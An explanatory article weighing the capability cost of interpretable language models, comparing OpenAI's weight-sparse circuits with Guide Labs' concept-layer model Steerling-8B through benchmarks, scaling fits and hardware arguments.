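Setting more of a model's weights to zero while keeping its total size fixed made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more places to put each nonzero weight, and the choice of place stores information. Picking one position out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, and one out of a billion takes about 30.

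That is a small gain for a model ten times the size. The team also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

Much of the loss in capability comes from hardware. AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for this can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else on the chip. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, engineers can either use the fast units, which will mostly multiply by zero, or pick out the nonzero weights and multiply them on units that are about 16 times slower. Gao and colleagues found that the slower units were better only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero.

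Some chips can skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed. Training is harder to speed up than running a finished model, because a weight at zero may need to become nonzero again. The software therefore has to calculate how much every weight should change, including the zeros.

Better software and training methods could make sparse models more efficient, and the team thinks there is considerable room to improve both. But it doesn't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones in efficiency, even on chips designed for them. Such a chip would need wiring to carry any weight to the right arithmetic unit, and this wiring would take up space that a chip designed for dense models could use for more arithmetic.

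### Steerling and its peers

Steerling-8B, the language model with a concept layer, looks far cheaper. Madsen and colleagues compared it with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks, before any training to follow instructions. The table shows the average and two of the tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words):

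| Model | Average of seven tests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** | **46.4** | **44.4** |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling is about six points behind, or roughly 10%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Madsen and colleagues conclude that a model can be both interpretable and competitive.

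The gap was wider after instruction training. On six tests, some of them harder, the instruction-trained Steerling averaged 33.6. Five comparable models averaged 45.4, ranging from 27.9 to 55.4.

Neither comparison can show how much the concept layer reduces capability, because the models differ in too many other ways. Steerling's developers trained it on a recent collection of web text, which they chose because it gave the best results among public datasets of its size. Better text can make up for less compute, so the data may explain some of Steerling's efficiency. Most of the other models' scores also come from their own developers, who may have used different test settings.

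Other differences lowered Steerling's scores but had nothing to do with naming concepts. Its developers made training progressively harder by masking more of each text, and they eventually masked too much. After the main run, the model scored 29.8% on MMLU, where guessing would give 25%. A short run with lighter masking raised this to 41.6%, while a similar run with heavy masking left it at 28%. The training text also contained little mathematics or code.

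LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling in design. It also generates text by diffusion, but it has no concept layer. LLaDA scored ten points higher on average, but it was also trained with more compute, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the concept layer.

### Models with and without a concept layer

A better test is to train pairs of models that differ only in the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues did this for ordinary next-token models and for diffusion models. At each of several compute budgets, they trained models of different sizes and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could buy. They then fitted the formula

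lowest loss = a × compute^α

in which a more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows:

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Fall in loss from ten times the compute, without concepts | Fall in loss from ten times the compute, with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% | 15.3% |

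Madsen and colleagues describe the cost as a small, fixed offset that doesn't grow with scale. The interpretable models improved faster with scale than ordinary ones, but Madsen and colleagues think this is mostly a side effect of using the same library of 33,732 concepts for models of every size, so they don't take the trend to mean that interpretable models would eventually overtake ordinary ones.

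In the smallest models, the concept layer is much larger than the transformer it belongs to:

| Parameters in the transformer | Parameters with the concept layer | Share in the concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 82.8 million | 89% |
| 86.5 million | 190.5 million | 55% |
| 780 million | 954 million | 18% |
| 5.7 billion | 6.0 billion | 5% |

The layer accounts for about two thirds of the arithmetic per token in the smallest of these models and about 4% in the largest, according to the paper's formula for compute. With the same compute, the smallest model can therefore train on only about a third as much text as it could without the layer, which raises its loss.

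This makes the improvement look faster than it is. Suppose the loss of ordinary models falls from 4.0 to 3.5 as compute grows, and the concept layer adds 0.4 at the smallest scale and 0.1 at the largest. The loss of models with the concept layer then falls from 4.4 to 3.6. They improve by 0.8 rather than 0.5, but their loss is higher than that of ordinary models at both scales.

The values of α therefore can't show how much capability a big model still loses. The experiment also covers a narrow range of compute. The paper describes it as three orders of magnitude, but the listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50. Direct comparisons between models with and without concepts cover only about a tenfold range. Steerling used roughly 700 times more compute than the top of that range.

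A more flexible formula, fitted only to the small models with concepts, predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is good evidence that models with concept layers keep improving fairly predictably. But to measure how much the concept layer reduces capability at that size, someone would have to train a second Steerling on the same text without it.

Guide Labs chose diffusion over next-token prediction partly because masks give the model a natural way to represent missing words. The pairs don't show whether this choice reduced capability, because both models in each pair are the same type. The compute figures also leave out the work of labelling 11 billion chunks of text with concepts.

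The cost also stays small only if the library does. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the same layer would make up less than 1% of a frontier model, but they also hope to expand the vocabulary to millions of concepts. The layer stores two lists of 4,096 numbers for each named concept, so a million named concepts would need

2 × 4,096 × 1,000,000 ≈ 8.2 billion

parameters, about as many as Steerling has in total. Compression could reduce this, though it can also make a model rely more on its residual.

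### Why one design costs so much more

OpenAI's method restricts nearly every weight in the model, while Steerling's concept layer comes after the transformer. The residual passes on whatever the concepts don't capture, so the finished model's logits are the same as if the transformer's output had skipped the layer.

The concept layer can still affect capability because training sometimes removes the residual or replaces the model's concepts with the correct labels. But the transformer can compute in whatever way works best. It loses this freedom without the residual, and the smaller model that Guide Labs trained without one never caught up with a similar model that had one.

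Steerling also keeps the benefits of superposition. It has 134,928 named and unnamed concepts but only 4,096 dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. If each concept had its own dimension, the model would need to be about 33 times as wide. The main weight matrices grow with the square of the width, so they would be about 1,000 times as large.

Sparse training pushes a model towards giving features their own channels, which loses much of this efficiency. Most of the extra weights are zero, but today's chips still have to process them. Gao and colleagues also suggest that a small amount of superposition might be fundamentally useful to a model, which would explain why some remains in their sparse models.

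A sparse circuit can show how a model reaches an answer. Steerling loses less capability, partly because it leaves most of the model's computation unexplained.

Some kinds of control barely reduce capability. When Guide Labs added steering practice to a short training run, the average score on five benchmarks was 51.9%, compared with 52.0% without it. Other goals involve trade-offs. Some measures of interpretability depend mainly on model size and others on the amount of training text, so developers with a fixed amount of compute can't get the best result on all of them at once. The best balance of model size and training text for predicting text may be different again.

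### Whether better design removes the trade-off

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) argue that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". They start from three requirements. A model should use concepts in the same sense as its users, so that, for example, making an apple bigger raises its score for "size". Its output should depend only on those concepts, and it should combine them in a way that people can follow, such as a weighted sum.

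By themselves, these requirements can lower accuracy. Concepts can't contain more information about the answer than the input they come from, and a simple rule may not use everything in the concepts:

information in the readable prediction ≤ information in the concepts ≤ information in the input

For example, a plant may die if it is too hot or too cold. In a weighted sum, a higher temperature can either always raise the plant's predicted chance of survival or always lower it, so the sum will get one of the extremes wrong even when given the exact temperature.

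Barbiero and colleagues recover the lost information with a residual, under two conditions. One is that the residual must not affect how the readable part learns. Suppose the readable part recognises apples by their roundness and size, while the residual can also use their texture. If texture is the easier clue, the model may come to rely on the residual, and the readable part may stop learning. To prevent this, they train the readable part on its own errors and let the residual learn only what is left. Steerling doesn't seem to meet this condition, since its concepts and residual are trained together on the same prediction loss.

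The other condition is that changing a concept must have the same effect on the whole model as on the readable part. Suppose the readable part gives "apple" a logit of 1.5 and texture adds 2.0, for a total of 3.5. If setting roundness to zero lowers the readable part's logit to 1.0, it must lower the total to 3.0.

Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built on their theory matched the performance of equivalent opaque models, which supports their claim that one model can have both a readable part and full accuracy. But this result isn't surprising, because an unrestricted residual can learn anything an opaque model can. In the apple example, a person can predict what happens when roundness changes but still can't explain the 2.0 that comes from texture. The trade-off remains, but it now depends on how accurate the readable part is by itself.

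People can also follow only a limited number of concepts at a time. Barbiero and colleagues tested how many of Steerling's named concepts its predictions depend on, excluding the unnamed ones. About 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the library, accounted for nearly all of the dependence they measured. They consider that too many for a person to inspect or combine directly.

### Useful patterns without names

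A library of human concepts can also limit a model's capability because people don't have names for everything that is useful to know. The clearest evidence comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for new ideas in the program.

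Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse alternatives. They kept the directions that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts these directions represented, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions.

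Four players are a small sample, and practice with this kind of puzzle may have helped them. Still, the result suggests AlphaZero used patterns that even very strong players hadn't fully recognised. A chess program limited to textbook concepts would have to do without these patterns or leave them in an uninterpreted residual. But the grandmasters seem to have learned some of them, so this part of the capability loss might shrink as people's own concepts improve. The researchers had selected concepts that were easy to teach, so the study doesn't show how many others people could learn.

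In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for such concepts. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only that word's embedding. In their demonstrations, one new word let people control the length of a model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

These examples mostly teach a model something that people already understand. It is harder for people to learn a model's concept, because they would have to see enough examples to use the new word correctly. Steerling's 101,196 unnamed concepts would be an obvious place to try. If people could learn some of them, developers could move them into the readable part of the model without losing anything useful.

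### Whether more capable models are easier to read

In 2019 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggested that readability might fall, rise and fall again as models become more capable, an idea Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat better ones form confused concepts, because they can't yet represent the right ones. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like ours. Beyond that point, they may develop better concepts that people find alien.

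Guide Labs found that its models became easier to understand as they grew, which looks like the rising part of this curve. But even Steerling, the largest of them, is far less capable than the leading models, so the results give little evidence about what happens at or above human level.

Guide Labs' measures might also miss the final fall in interpretability. If a very capable model came to rely on alien ideas, it could represent them as unnamed concepts. Its named concepts might still match their labels, and the concept contribution could stay high because it includes unnamed concepts. To detect the change, researchers would need to track the share that comes from named concepts alone.

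The fitted curves don't show where the improvement stops, either. Several of them level off only at the best score a measure allows, and Madsen and colleagues say they can't determine the true limit from their small models. Gao and colleagues raise the more pessimistic possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, even a sparse model might have circuits too large for people to understand.

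### The distance to the leading models

In June 2026, Barbiero and colleagues called Steerling-8B the largest concept-based model available. It is still far behind the frontier. It scored 46.4% on MMLU before instruction training and 44.6% afterwards. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of progress, describes knowledge tests such as MMLU as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them.

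The gap is even wider in programming. Before instruction training, Steerling solved 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions. Developers now test leading models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from software projects. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* estimates that the odds of solving one of these tasks have grown about 5.8-fold a year. At that rate, if a model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model released a year later would have an 85% chance.

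Madsen and colleagues think, based on their scaling results, that an interpretable frontier model is feasible. The results don't rule this out, and a concept layer would add little arithmetic to a very large transformer. But more of the computation would be unexplained, because the transformer beneath the layer would be much larger than Steerling's.

OpenAI's team has the more modest aim of building a sparse model as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and looking for patterns in the sparse model's circuits that also occur in frontier models. To save compute, the team also suggests training sparse models to match a frontier model only on a narrow subject, such as deception or refusing requests.

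*From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that the price per input token fell about 60-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, a much more capable model from 2026. If prices keep falling, a sparse model as good as GPT-3 may become cheap enough to build and study. But dense models would become cheaper too, so lower prices alone won't close the gap between sparse and dense models.
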